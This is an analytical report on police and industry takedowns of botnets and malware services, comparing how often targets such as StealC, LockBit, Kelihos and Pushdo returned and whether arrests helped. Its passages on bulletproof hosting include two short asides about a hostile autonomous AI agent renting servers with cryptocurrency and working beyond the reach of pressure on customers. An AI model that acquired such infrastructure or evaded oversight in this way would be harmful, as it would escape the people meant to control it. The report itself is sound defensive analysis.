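The FBI said it had tested its files extensively and examined their source code to make sure they would not damage anything else. Nobody appears to have reported serious harm from the Emotet or Qakbot removals, but owners who did not know that the police had changed their computers would have had little reason to blame the operation for a later fault. The failed file move in the Emotet uninstaller was harmless, but it shows that police can send a file containing a mistake to tens of thousands of machines.

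Requiring owners' consent before cleaning their computers is reasonable when police know who the owners are and have time to ask. The FBI had time with Coreflood because seizing the domain names cut the operators off from the infected computers while it collected owners' signatures. Qakbot's customers were using infected computers to prepare ransomware attacks, and police could not have identified many of the owners from an internet address alone. Waiting for permission would have put other people at risk as well as the owners. That is a good argument for acting first, but police should still tell owners soon afterwards, because owners have to find whatever else the malware installed.

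## Repeated operations against malware that is rented out

Emotet and Qakbot supplied other criminals, as many malware services do. Their developers rent or sell the malware to customers, who use it for intrusions, extortion and fraud (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). A takedown removes one supplier, but the customers keep their skills and money and can go to a competitor.

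Police have responded by targeting several suppliers at once, and by targeting suppliers again when they recover. They have also tried to make criminals distrust the remaining suppliers.

### What the customer rents

The operator of Smokeloader, known as Superstar, ran a pay-per-install service on his own botnet, which made him a single target. He also kept a database of his customers, which police seized and used to find them. Police detained or questioned five people and searched some customers' homes.

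StealC, a password stealer on sale since January 2023, has no such centre. IBM's *StealC you later*, written with the security firm Proofpoint, describes how a customer buys an installer for a control panel and runs the panel on his own server. He uses it to build copies of the malware, spreads them himself, and receives the stolen passwords on the same server. Seizing the developers' computers would leave the customers' servers running. The security firm ESET found 73 separate clusters of StealC activity, according to LeMagIT's *Opération Endgame*.

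A password stealer also does much of its damage as soon as it sends the passwords to the criminals. Disconnecting the infected computer from their servers afterwards does not undo the theft, so police have to recover the stolen data and warn its owners too.

### Operation Endgame, 2024 and 2025

Operation Endgame is a joint campaign by European and North American police, started under German leadership and coordinated by the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust. It mainly targets the malware that gives criminals their first access to a computer, because ransomware groups depend on it.

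| Action days | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Arrests and warrants announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–29 May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Bumblebee, Smokeloader, Pikabot, TrickBot | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | 4 arrests, 10 warrants |
| 19–22 May 2025 | Latrodectus, Qakbot, DanaBot, TrickBot, WarmCookie | About 300 | 650 | 20 warrants |
| 10–13 November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 | 1 arrest |
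| 15–19 June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | None |
| 9–11 November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | None |

The six malware families in the first round were linked to at least 15 ransomware groups. Europol's figure for domains was 2,000, while heise online's *Operation Endgame* gives the German authorities' figure of 1,300. The two may have counted at different times. Nordot's *Four arrested in world’s largest malware network operation, Europol says* reports that one suspect had earned at least €69 million by renting out criminal infrastructure. Police then took several cryptocurrency exchanges offline and pursued Smokeloader's customers.

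The second round targeted new malware and groups that had re-emerged after the first. TrickBot was a target both times, and Spamhaus' *Operation Endgame* also lists Qakbot, which the FBI had removed from infected computers in 2023. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reports that the 20 people named in the warrants had already been criminally charged. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* notes that DanaBot had resurfaced by the third round.

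In the third round, police took down more than three times as many servers as in the second but only 20 domains, according to National Technology's *Europol leads global strike on cybercrime networks*. The main suspect behind Rhadamanthys, another password stealer, had access to more than 100,000 of his victims' cryptocurrency wallets. Greek police had made the only arrest a week earlier, detaining the main suspect behind VenomRAT, a program for controlling other people's computers remotely.

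Server counts are a poor way to compare these rounds, because a control server for thousands of bots counts the same as a rented machine used by one StealC customer.

### June 2026: SocGholish, Amadey and StealC

The three targets in June 2026 had different functions. SocGholish infected visitors to hacked websites by offering them a fake browser update. Amadey was a loader that spread mainly through phishing emails and often installed StealC, which stole the victim's passwords.

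On 18 June, police announced that they had taken down 106 servers and domains used by SocGholish and cleaned 14,971 hacked websites, many belonging to businesses such as restaurants and garages. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* links SocGholish to Evil Corp, the Russian group behind the Dridex banking malware. Investigators also found leaked logins for 1.4 million WordPress sites, so the clean-up reached about 1 per cent of the sites criminals might have entered, although most of those sites may never have carried the malware.

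The announcement about Amadey and StealC followed on 24 June. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) gives a combined total of 326 servers and 142 domains for all three targets. IBM attributes 296 of the servers and 66 of the domains to Amadey and StealC. The remaining 30 servers and 76 domains add up to the 106 that police reported for SocGholish. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* gives a count of about 200 Amadey and StealC servers, probably because that figure covers only Microsoft's part of the work.

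StealC had no central server to seize, so researchers had to find the customers' servers one by one. IBM and Proofpoint collected as many copies of StealC as they could and extracted the settings hidden in each, including the address of its control server. They built a program that imitated an infected computer to see what else customers were installing. They also found a flaw in StealC's control panel, which helped the police disrupt the network.

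Microsoft sued the operators of StealC and Amadey together with some of their customers. Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026) reports that AI tools helped Microsoft's investigators find that the two programs used the same infrastructure, although different criminals had developed them. This let the company's lawyers treat both as one conspiracy under the racketeering statute it had used against ZeuS. American court orders mainly covered domains in the United States, while Shadowserver and its partners worked with police to take over others abroad.

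Microsoft said it had cut criminals off from more than 18,000 computers. That is roughly 13 per cent of the number of infected computers it had linked to Amadey and StealC in the first two weeks of May alone, which was more than 140,000. The true share is uncertain, because some of the 140,000 may no longer have been infected by June.

The warnings to victims reached further. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) used Dutch police data on 384,781 devices infected over almost a year, from which about 9.9 million different logins were stolen. Shadowserver sent the details to network owners and national response teams. Once a victim changes a stolen password, the thief can no longer use it, even if the thief's server is still running.

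Police and their partners also restricted the use of €41 million in cryptocurrency. They announced no arrests, according to Centrum.cz's *Operace Endgame rozbila zázemí tří malwarů, které kradly hesla nepozorovaně*.

### November 2026: were StealC's servers rebuilt or missed?

Less than five months later, police took down another 102 StealC servers. Operation Endgame's *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks* gives these figures for the round:

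| Target | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Gootloader | 14 | 218 |
| CastleRAT | 120 | 39 |
| StealC | 102 | None listed |

The server counts add up to 236, one more than the announced total, perhaps because one machine served two of the programs. Gootloader was a loader hidden in fake legal documents on hacked websites, and police cleaned 681 of those sites. Otto cites American figures of at least 25,000 infected computers, 44 ransomware victims in the United States and $28.8 million in losses. CastleRAT gave criminals remote control of infected computers. Just over 40,000 victims had a total of 6.4 million logins stolen, and some reports wrongly gave the number of logins as the number of victims.

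According to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*, Germany's BKA said that StealC's operators adapted and restarted their infrastructure after June, and that investigators then traced the new servers. This is the best evidence that the servers were mostly rebuilt. Two weeks before the November action, Ahmed (2026) had also reported a comeback under a new name in *StealC Malware Returns as Stadia RAT After Operation Endgame Takedown*.

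Police may have missed some of the 102 servers in June. The published figures do not separate new servers from old ones, and there were dozens of independent clusters, so the first operation probably did not find them all. The word "rebuilding" may also suggest more central effort than StealC needed, because a customer who still had the installer could rent another server and set up a new panel himself.

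Many of the new servers were at Virtualine, a bulletproof host (a company that rents servers to criminals and ignores complaints about them). In March 2026 Virtualine had begun selling a protection plan that promised to move a customer's server to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on if police sent an official request about it. A takedown that relies on asking hosts to disconnect servers would achieve little against such a company.

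The FBI seized the main domain of the hosting company Virtualine in October 2026, and German and Dutch police shut down its service. Within hours the company claimed on a second domain that it could rebrand and resume business within a day. Parts of its network were still reachable afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider* (2026). But other networks were carrying much less of its traffic, which the security company Silent Push regards as a usual sign of serious trouble. An autonomous agent with cryptocurrency could presumably have rented from Virtualine as easily as a person could.

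### How often police would have to strike

The five main rounds of Endgame began 357, 175, 217 and 147 days apart. If each strike took a service completely offline for two weeks, strikes every 147 days would keep it offline about 10 per cent of the time. To keep it offline half the time, police would have to strike every four weeks. Microsoft came much closer to continuous pressure against TrickBot, removing some replacement servers within hours, but that campaign targeted one botnet and lasted a few weeks.

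Besides downtime, the criminals risk arrest and the loss of their money. German authorities reported that by November 2026 the campaign had disrupted 17 malware variants, resulted in 47 arrest warrants, and seized or frozen more than €270 million since 2024. Carsten Meywirth, head of the BKA's cybercrime department, argued that anyone who rebuilds "leaves new leads that we will pursue", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*. The second StealC operation supports his claim as far as servers are concerned, but it led to no arrests, charges or cryptocurrency seizures.

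### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the devices they left behind

Some operators rent out the infected machines themselves. In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices. Most were cheap devices such as webcams, video recorders and home routers. The operators sold access to other criminals, who used the devices for denial-of-service attacks.

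American court documents cited in Pplware's *Europol ajudou EUA a desmantelar botnets* attribute more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru, 90,000 to JackSkid, 25,000 to Kimwolf and 1,000 to Mossad. An attack in November 2025, attributed to Aisuru and Kimwolf, reached 31.4 terabits per second but lasted only 35 seconds. Kimwolf and JackSkid could also infect devices behind a firewall.

The authorities disabled the control servers, and Germany and Canada also targeted the people running the botnets. These actions did not repair the infected devices. All four botnets were variants of Mirai, a family of malware that typically blocks competing malware while it is running. Once it stops, a device with the same weak password or unpatched flaw can be infected again by whoever finds it first.

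Aisuru itself had grown this way. After American authorities took control of the Rapper Bot botnet in August 2025, rivals competed for tens of thousands of freed devices, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Aisuru took a large share of them. It is unclear who took over the devices freed in March 2026, but the Rapper Bot case suggests that a takedown can supply a competitor with machines as well as customers.

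### Lumma and LockBit

Lumma was one of StealC's main competitors. Microsoft linked it to more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months before the May 2025 takedown. The company seized or blocked about 2,300 domains, while the US Justice Department seized the sites customers used to reach their control panels. Lumma's developers were working to restore the service within days. The security firm Trend Micro found that Lumma's activity was close to its earlier level by July.

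Lumma declined more noticeably that autumn, after unknown people, possibly competitors, published the names and personal details of alleged members of the group. Its Telegram accounts were also compromised, so customers could not be sure whom they were dealing with. Trend Micro saw customers moving to other stealers, including StealC. Exposure apparently damaged Lumma more than the loss of its domains did, but its activity began to rise again in late October.

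The operation against LockBit is the best-known attempt by police to use exposure deliberately. LockBit was a ransomware service whose customers, called affiliates, carried out the attacks and paid the developers a share of the ransoms. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners seized 34 servers and took over the website where LockBit published victims' stolen files. There they published information about LockBit, including the user names of nearly 200 affiliates. Affiliates who logged in saw a message saying that police had their details. Investigators also announced that LockBit had kept data belonging to victims who had paid to have it deleted.

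LockBit had a new site within five days. In May the British agency named the man it believed to be the leader, and the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on him. The agency said that active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and monthly attacks in Britain by 73 per cent. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that ransom payments to LockBit fell by about 79 per cent in the second half of 2024. In 2025 an unknown hacker published a database from the group's affiliate panel. LockBit nevertheless released a new version of its ransomware that September.

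### Does damage to trust outlast the loss of servers?

IBM and Proofpoint, which took part in the June operation, predicted that it would damage StealC's reputation and drive away customers. Police evidently expect something similar. The Operation Endgame website has a Russian-language version that presents the campaign as a television series, asks who is hiding the biggest secret this season, and invites readers to get in touch. Its makers presumably want criminals to wonder which of their partners is talking to the police.

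LockBit is the strongest evidence for the claim, because the group replaced its servers in days but did not get its former business back that year. But loss of trust was only one of the pressures on it. Sanctions made it legally risky for victims to pay, which would have reduced LockBit's income even if every affiliate had trusted it. A fall in LockBit's attacks also does not mean an equal fall in ransomware, because some affiliates moved to other services, as Lumma's customers did.

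StealC is evidence against the claim. By late June its customers knew that police had exploited a flaw in the control panel and recovered millions of stolen passwords, yet by November there were 102 servers to take down. This may be partly because StealC's customers didn't have to trust its developers much. A customer with his own server needed working software and occasional updates. LockBit's affiliates used a shared panel, and victims had to believe that the group would keep its word after they paid, so exposure threatened much more of its business.

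Criminals can also abandon a damaged name. Virtualine had already used several, including Secury, Massgod and Lanedo. A new name has no reputation to attract customers, so changing it still hurts the business, but probably less for a host that advertises on the same forums than for a ransomware group that has to convince its victims to pay. A hostile agent that worked alone and sold nothing would have no customers to frighten away, so police would have to apply this kind of pressure to whoever rented it servers.

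## How often takedown targets came back

StealC came back less than five months after its first takedown, if a return means renewed activity by the same operators or the same code. But police and researchers also ask whether anyone has regained control of the same victims, and whether total harm has returned to its previous level, no matter who causes it.

### One group under several definitions

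LockBit had a new website within days of the police operation against it, and *Inside LockBit* (2025) reports that the group stayed active throughout 2024. However, its income did not recover, because ransom payments had fallen sharply.

The average ransom also seems to have fallen. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collects three figures: about $53,000 per attack in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023, about $30,000 in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025. They come from different counts, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

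Victims may remain at risk after a takedown even if the original operation doesn't return. Affiliates who had left LockBit could attack the same companies with other software. Rapper Bot is a clearer example, because its operator lost control of the infected devices but many soon became part of Aisuru, another botnet.

### Booters: the sites and the attacks

*Assessing the Aftermath*, a study conducted with police, measured both the seized booters and denial-of-service attacks worldwide. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Of these, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. On 5 May 2023 American authorities seized the domains of 11 booters, nine of which they had seized once before. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours.

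The revived sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the seized ones had. Some users may not have found the new addresses, and others may have been afraid because Britain's National Crime Agency had set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered.

To see whether attacks had fallen too, the researchers used four sets of records covering two years. Two came from networks of honeypots, decoy machines that imitate the badly configured servers booters use to amplify their attacks. The other two came from the security company Netscout and from booters' own published attack totals.

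The statistical model predicts each week's attacks from the long-term trend, the time of year and the takedown. To account for the takedown, it multiplies the prediction by e^b, where b is estimated from the data. For the Hopscotch honeypots, b was −0.499 and e^−0.499 is about 0.61, or 39 per cent fewer attacks than the model predicts without the takedown. The last column below converts the other estimates in the same way, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

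| Records | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% (3–62%) |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% (13–63%) |
| Netscout, attacks of the type booters favour | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% (4–26%) |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% (5–20%) |

The fall in attacks lasted about six weeks at most. The seizures may not have caused all of it, because attacks also fell significantly in two of the four sets of records around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The second wave of seizures had no significant effect in any of the four.

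The number of attacks, which is what matters to victims, recovered even though almost half the booters seized in the first wave had not returned and the revived sites stayed quiet. Other booters carried out the attacks. The two that accounted for more than half of all reported attacks survived both waves, and new small services opened.

An earlier, much cheaper measure had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning British users that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months, while attacks elsewhere increased. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

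### Pushdo and the world's spam

The Pushdo botnet, also known as Cutwail, sent 15 to 20 per cent of the world's spam in 2009. Some of its control servers were apparently at Real Host, a Latvian internet company. On 1 August, the networks that connected Real Host to the internet cut it off. Pushdo's activity fell by as much as 90 per cent but quickly recovered, according to *Latvian ISP closure dents Cutwail botnet*. Total spam fell by 38 per cent, more than Pushdo's share, so Real Host probably served other spammers too. Spam was back to normal within days, according to Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009).

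In August 2010, researchers at the security company Lastline traced 30 Pushdo control servers to eight hosting companies. They contacted all eight and got nearly 20 servers taken down, but some did not respond (Krebs on Security (2010)). SC Media's *Spam volume plunges in wake of Pushdo takedown* reported that spam dropped almost immediately.

The effect looks much smaller worldwide. Pushdo was then sending about 10 per cent of all spam, but SPAMfighter's *Botnet Takedowns Shrink E-Mail Junk, Though Temporarily* cites Kaspersky figures showing a fall of only 1.5 per cent. Other spammers seem to have replaced most of Pushdo's output immediately.

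That conclusion may be wrong, because Kaspersky also reported spam as a share of all email, which was 82.3 per cent that quarter. If the share had fallen by 1.5 percentage points, 83.8 of every 100 emails had previously been spam. Removing a tenth of that spam would leave 75.4 spam messages among 91.6 emails, or 82.3 per cent. The complete loss of Pushdo, with nobody replacing it, would therefore have lowered the share by only about that much.

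Pushdo returned, though it is unclear when. A National Crime Agency presentation (2014) showed it as the first step in spreading GameOver Zeus. Pushdo emailed a loader called Upatre, which then installed the banking malware.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues modelled the spam sent from individual internet providers before and after past takedowns (*Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*). Most takedowns reduced spam in the short term, but few had a long-term effect, and the effect of most was minimal after six weeks. Effects tended to last longest when the operation seized equipment. Some takedowns that reduced spam worldwide increased it in particular countries.

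Even the result of the McColo shutdown depends on what one measures. FireEye told Dark Reading that the botnets hosted there no longer sent any spam, but Nadji and colleagues report that total spam recovered.

### What happened to three malware families in 2015 and 2016

Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Marked for Disruption*, used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security products. They examined one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016 and linked each malicious file to the server and program that delivered it. Police acted against three of the malware operations in the data that autumn.

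The network delivering Dridex, malware that stole banking passwords, kept growing while authorities redirected Dridex traffic to sinkholes from October to December. It grew until about the end of February, then shrank. The authorities may have sinkholed the control servers while other machines delivered the malware. The operators may also have expanded the network in retaliation, or because they expected trouble after one of them was arrested in August. But the records begin only eight days before the operation, so the network may already have been growing.

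Activity from Dorkbot, a worm that also installed other malware, declined briefly after a sinkhole and seizure operation in December but showed no lasting change. The activity had been erratic before the takedown too, and the operators were already moving from one server to another.

Upatre activity fell sharply for several weeks after Russian police moved against the group behind Dyre, the banking malware Upatre commonly installed. In April, Upatre switched from email services to generated Russian domain names and a file-hosting site. This may have been a response to the police action, but it came five months later. The study also tracked each malware family as a whole, so it could not show whether the same people were still running Upatre.

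### Seized names that went back on sale

Defenders can make a return easier by letting a seized domain name expire. *Cracking the Wall of Confinement*, a 2019 study by Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues, identified 625,692 seized domains from about six years of records and checked with a registrar twice a week whether they were available. About 350,000 of them, or 56 per cent, had become available to register again, as had 14 per cent of those seized in the previous ten months.

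Most of the released names were probably little use to criminals. Defenders had registered nearly two-thirds of the sinkholed names before anyone used them, mostly because a domain generation algorithm would produce them. Bots whose list of domains changes with the date usually have no reason to look up last year's names.

The researchers found 133 domain names that had been active between seizures by two different defenders. Archived web pages existed for 28 of them and confirmed that criminals had reused two. One belonged to an illicit pharmacy that lost the domain three times and kept the same contact address throughout, and the other belonged to a hacking group called UGNazi. Two is a minimum because control servers seldom have web pages to archive.

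The Conficker Working Group made a more serious mistake. Its sinkhole depended on three domain names that the group owned, and it let them expire in February 2011. Whoever bought the first of them that May could control where 88,392 seized Conficker names pointed. In July 2018, nearly 30,000 of the seized names still depended on the expired ones. One later buyer may have been a university researcher, and nobody knows what the others did with the traffic. Conficker's signature check should have stopped the buyers from sending new code to infected computers, but they could have collected those computers' addresses.

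### Fifteen operations compared

There is less evidence on recent campaigns. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) reports that Bumblebee and TrickBot were targets in both of the first two rounds of Operation Endgame. The other four malware families from the first round were not targeted in the second, but this does not show that they had disappeared, because police may have had other priorities.

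Password theft also continued on a large scale after the Lumma takedown of May 2025. Shadowserver (2026) reports that StealC stole almost 30 million logins between 4 July 2025 and 16 June 2026, or more than 80,000 a day. Without earlier figures for StealC, it is impossible to say how much of this theft former Lumma customers committed.

The table covers better-documented operations against botnets or malware services, all at least a year old. Days to return are counted from the action or its announcement to the first reported activity by the same operators or code. "None known" means published accounts of the operation mention no arrest or no return.

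| Target | First seen | Action | Share removed | Arrests at the time | Days to return | About a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srizbi | By April 2008 | November 2008 | Unknown | None known | 14 | Operators reportedly using Xarvester |
| Conficker | November 2008 | February 2009 | 99.99% of generated names | None known | 4 | Author inactive, millions of machines infected |
| Pushdo | Unknown | August 2009 | Up to 90% of activity | None known | A few | Active |
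| Pushdo | Unknown | August 2010 | About two-thirds of known servers | None known | Unknown | Unknown, active in 2014 |
| Rustock | Unknown | March 2011 | Unknown | None known | None known | No known return |
| Kelihos, second version | Unknown | March 2012 | All genuine peer-list entries | None known | About 1 | Third version active |
| ZeroAccess | Mid-2009 | December 2013 | Unknown | None known | Up to 1 | A remnant active |
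| GameOver Zeus | September 2011 | June 2014 | Unknown | Alleged leader escaped | About 35 | Original network had not recovered |
| Kelihos | Late 2010 | April 2017 | Unknown | Operator | None known | No known return |
| Necurs | By 2012 | March 2020 | All bots, by design | None known | None known | Largely gone |
| TrickBot | 2016 | October 2020 | 94% of identified servers | None known | 2 | Active |
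| Emotet | 2014 | January 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | 291 | Active |
| Qakbot | Unknown | August 2023 | Unknown | None known | 104 | Unknown, a target again in May 2025 |
| LockBit | By January 2020 | February 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | 5 | Active, with much lower income |
| Lumma | Unknown | May 2025 | Unknown | None known | A few | Unknown |

Twelve of the 15 targets returned, and the other three (20 per cent) have no known return. For the 11 returns with at least an approximate date, the median time to return was between four and seven days, if "a few" days means three to seven. If the other three are counted as never returning, the median for all 15 is still no more than two weeks.

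These figures count the first renewed activity as a return, whether or not the target recovered. Qakbot's return, for example, was only a small email campaign. Only Pushdo in 2009 and Lumma in 2025 are clearly known to have regained something like their earlier level of activity.

### How the choice of cases affects the figures

Famous botnets are overrepresented. Researchers look for new versions of Emotet and report them within hours, whereas few people would notice the return of an obscure botnet. This makes returns look faster and more common than they are. More systematic collections can have the same problem. The database of takedowns in Shirazi's *Botnet Takedown Initiatives* (2015) began with a Google search, which finds the operations that attracted publicity.

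Pushdo and Kelihos each appear twice in the table because they came back. If each botnet is counted once, two of 13 (15 per cent) stayed away after the earliest action listed against them, and three (23 per cent) stayed away after the latest.

The booters show how strong this effect can be. Nearly half of those seized in the first wave never returned. All 11 seized in the second wave came back, but nine of them had already shown that they would rebuild, and the operators most likely to give up were gone by then.

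Other biases instead make returns look less common than they are. Companies tend to publicise their successes, and operators can come back under a new name that nobody connects with the old one. Recent targets have also had less time to return. Emotet came back, but someone who checked nine months after its takedown would have counted it as gone.

### Why some targets stayed away

Some takedowns may have lasted because they disconnected every control server, which clearly matters for the machines already infected. When hosts disconnected some of the control servers of Grum, a spam botnet, in July 2012, its operators set up six more in Ukraine. FireEye and its partners got those and the original Russian server disconnected overnight, according to eWeek's *Grum Botnet Shutdown Sharply Cuts Spam Levels but for How Long*. Microsoft's *Researchers knock out the Grum botnet* reported that Grum's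 bots could not switch to a new server once the main one was gone, so the operators would have had to start again.

Even a complete takedown does not stop operators who are willing to start again, as the Kelihos operators did. The table cannot show how much completeness helps in general, because the share removed is unknown in nine cases and is measured in five different units in the other six.

Arrests appear to have ended some botnets. Kelihos returned repeatedly until police caught its operator in 2017. Mega-D, another spam botnet, is presumed dead after the FBI arrested the man accused of running it in December 2010, according to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns*. But Dridex grew after one of its operators was arrested, and more than half of the first-wave booters returned even though police arrested seven people. The outcome may depend heavily on whether police catch the one person who can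 rebuild the service. Rustock and Necurs did not return, despite no known arrests.

A botnet may also stay down because its operators chose to do something else. Necurs had been shrinking for about three years before Microsoft acted, and ZeroAccess's operators announced their surrender while they could still send commands. But lost interest could explain any botnet that never returned, so the explanation is only useful with evidence from before the takedown. That evidence exists for Necurs but not for Rustock.

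The table doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because the three targets that didn't come back fit more than one of them. Police arrested Kelihos's operator at the same time as defenders took over his network. Necurs's operators lost contact with their bots when their business was already declining. Rustock's operators lost their servers, but nobody knows why they didn't rebuild. A takedown can also lead operators to move on by making the business more expensive or frightening, so their decision isn't always separate from the takedown.

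A fair test would compare these botnets with similar ones that nobody attacked, because some of those end too. In early 2011, Swizzor's operators stopped distributing new malware for no known reason, and Harnig's operators also appear to have shut down on their own. A takedown of either botnet a month earlier would probably have counted as a lasting success.

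## Arresting the operators, and what replaces arrest when there is no operator

Defenders took over the Kelihos botnet several times, and its operator kept rebuilding it until Spanish police arrested him in 2017. Many people in the security industry saw arrest as the step most takedowns lacked. In 2013 Brian Foster of Damballa told Lemos that criminals had been able to rebuild nearly every botnet, partly because nobody had arrested and prosecuted them.

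An arrest can help in four ways. It removes someone who knows how to rebuild the botnet. It gives police that person's computers, passwords and records. It may deter other criminals, and it may make the suspect's partners afraid of one another. How much an arrest achieves depends largely on the suspect's role in the business.

### Mariposa: three operators and a toolmaker

The leader of the Spanish gang behind Mariposa, who called himself Netkairo, normally hid his internet address with an anonymising service. After the takedown of 23 December 2009 he panicked and connected directly from his home computer, according to The Register's *How FBI, police busted massive botnet* (2010). This let investigators trace him. On 22 January he bribed an internet provider to recover a control domain, according to a timeline by Bustamante (2010) of Panda Security. He then used his bots to attack Defence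 Intelligence, the Canadian company that had discovered the botnet. The attack left several universities and government offices without connections for hours. Police arrested him on 3 February, and material on his computers led them to two partners three weeks later.

Panda concluded that the three men lacked advanced hacking skills. They had bought their malware, the Butterfly kit, from Matjaž Škorjanc, a 23-year-old Slovenian. Slovenian police arrested him that July. AFP's *Suspected 'Mariposa Botnet' creator arrested* (2010) reports the FBI's claim that he had sold the software to hundreds of other criminals.

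Škorjanc's arrest produced better evidence than the arrests in Spain. Each copy of the kit contained a licence under its buyer's nickname, and his records linked the nicknames to sales. The Christian Science Monitor's *How the FBI and Interpol trapped the world's biggest Butterfly botnet* describes how investigators were using those records in 2011 against Metulji, another very large botnet built with the kit. Police had just arrested two of Metulji's operators in Bosnia and Slovenia.

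Metulji is also evidence against deterrence, because its operators used a newer version of the kit despite the publicity about the earlier arrests. Luis Corrons of Panda called them "either not concerned about going to jail or just plain stupid". Brewster, in *FBI captures Mariposa mastermind*, quotes his earlier warning that Škorjanc's customers were already creating new botnets.

A Slovenian court sentenced Škorjanc to four years and ten months in prison in December 2013. For a few years, prison kept criminals from using his skills, but he still had them afterward. He later became chief technology officer of NiceHash, whose customers sell computing power for cryptocurrency mining, according to KrebsOnSecurity. In 2019 German police arrested him again, on American charges over Mariposa and the criminal forum Darkode.

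The Darkode case also gives some idea of how arrests affect trust. One of the forum's alleged administrators talked to the FBI at length in 2013 and said he had given a journalist the real name of another malware author. Anonymous readers who claimed to know the forum argued under the KrebsOnSecurity article about who had been an informant. Nobody can verify their claims, but police would probably welcome the suspicion.

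### Bredolab: one customer's supplier among several

Bredolab was a loader whose operator rented out parts of his botnet. Dutch police watched its control servers for about a month, then took down 143 of them in October 2010. The suspect, Georgy Avanesov, tried to retake control and attacked LeaseWeb, the hosting company whose network he had been using. The attack used 220,000 infected computers, according to eWeek's *Bredolab Botnet Suspect Busted in Takedown*. It stopped when three servers in Paris went offline, and Armenian police arrested Avanesov at Yerevan airport within hours of the takedown, according to The Register's *Bredolab botnet suspect cuffed in Armenia* (2010).

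Investigators believed he had earned up to $139,000 a month by renting out the botnet, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2010). An Armenian court sentenced him to four years in May 2012, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported.

Police moved very quickly, but part of Bredolab was working again within days. Control servers in Kazakhstan and Russia were sending bots commands to install a fake antivirus program and send spam. FireEye thought a second group was responsible, using either a leaked copy of the code or bots rented from Avanesov, according to The Register's *Undead Bredolab zombie network lashes out from the grave* (2010). KrebsOnSecurity's *Bredolab Botmaster 'Birdie' Still at Large* (2012) reported that a man who appeared to have helped develop and maintain Bredolab was still free in March 2012.

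The Internet Governance Project's *Dutch police inflates Bredolab botnet success by factor of ten* (2010) compared the case to arresting a drug dealer, whom another dealer soon replaces. The article argued that the infected machines were the real problem, and that arrests could not replace the slow work of internet providers cleaning them. It also questioned the police figure of 30 million infections and suggested that three million was more likely.

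### Levashov and the authors of Mirai

Peter Levashov, a Russian, had run botnets including Storm, Waledac and Kelihos since the late 1990s, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Peter Levashov*. Spanish police arrested him in Barcelona on 7 April 2017, two weeks after a US court issued the warrant. The FBI began blocking Kelihos's domains the next day. Court orders also let it run substitute servers and block any command the operator might send to regain control, according to the department's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Dismantle Kelihos Botnet*.

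The arrest and the technical takeover came together, as Shadowserver Foundation's *Kelihos.E Botnet* (2017) also describes, so nobody can fully separate their effects. The earlier takeovers offer a rough comparison. CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* reports that Levashov rebuilt the botnet in a sturdier form after each of them. He was free then and in custody after the last one, so the arrest probably made the difference. CrowdStrike also found that only one version of Kelihos ever ran at a time, contrary to what several researchers believed, so apparently nobody else was running the code when Levashov went to jail.

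Prosecutors asked for 12 to 14.5 years for the creator of the Kelihos botnet, but in July 2021 a judge sentenced him to the 33 months he had already served. The judge considered him "not in a position to offend again", according to The Record's *Kelihos botnet creator sentenced to time served*.

Mirai infected security cameras, home routers and similar devices. In 2016 its operators used it to keep Brian Krebs's security website offline for nearly four days, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018). Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, three Americans in their early twenties, pleaded guilty in December 2017. The US Department of Justice's *Hackers' Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance* announced their sentences in September 2018. They had helped investigators so much that the government asked for their sentences to be reduced by 85 per cent, according to WeLiveSecurity's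 *Mirai's architects avoid prison* (2018). Each received five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, which included more work for the FBI.

Packet Storm's *Mirai Botnet Creators Praised For Helping FBI Wont Serve Prison Time* reports that Mirai's creators helped with the 2017 takeover of Kelihos and with limiting attacks that exploited a widely used type of server software. The FBI had gained the skills of the people it caught, which is more than most arrests achieve. But Jha had published Mirai's source code in 2016, and a plea agreement could not undo that. Other criminals have since used the code to build botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf.

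### Is arrest the decisive step?

| Target | Leading figure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
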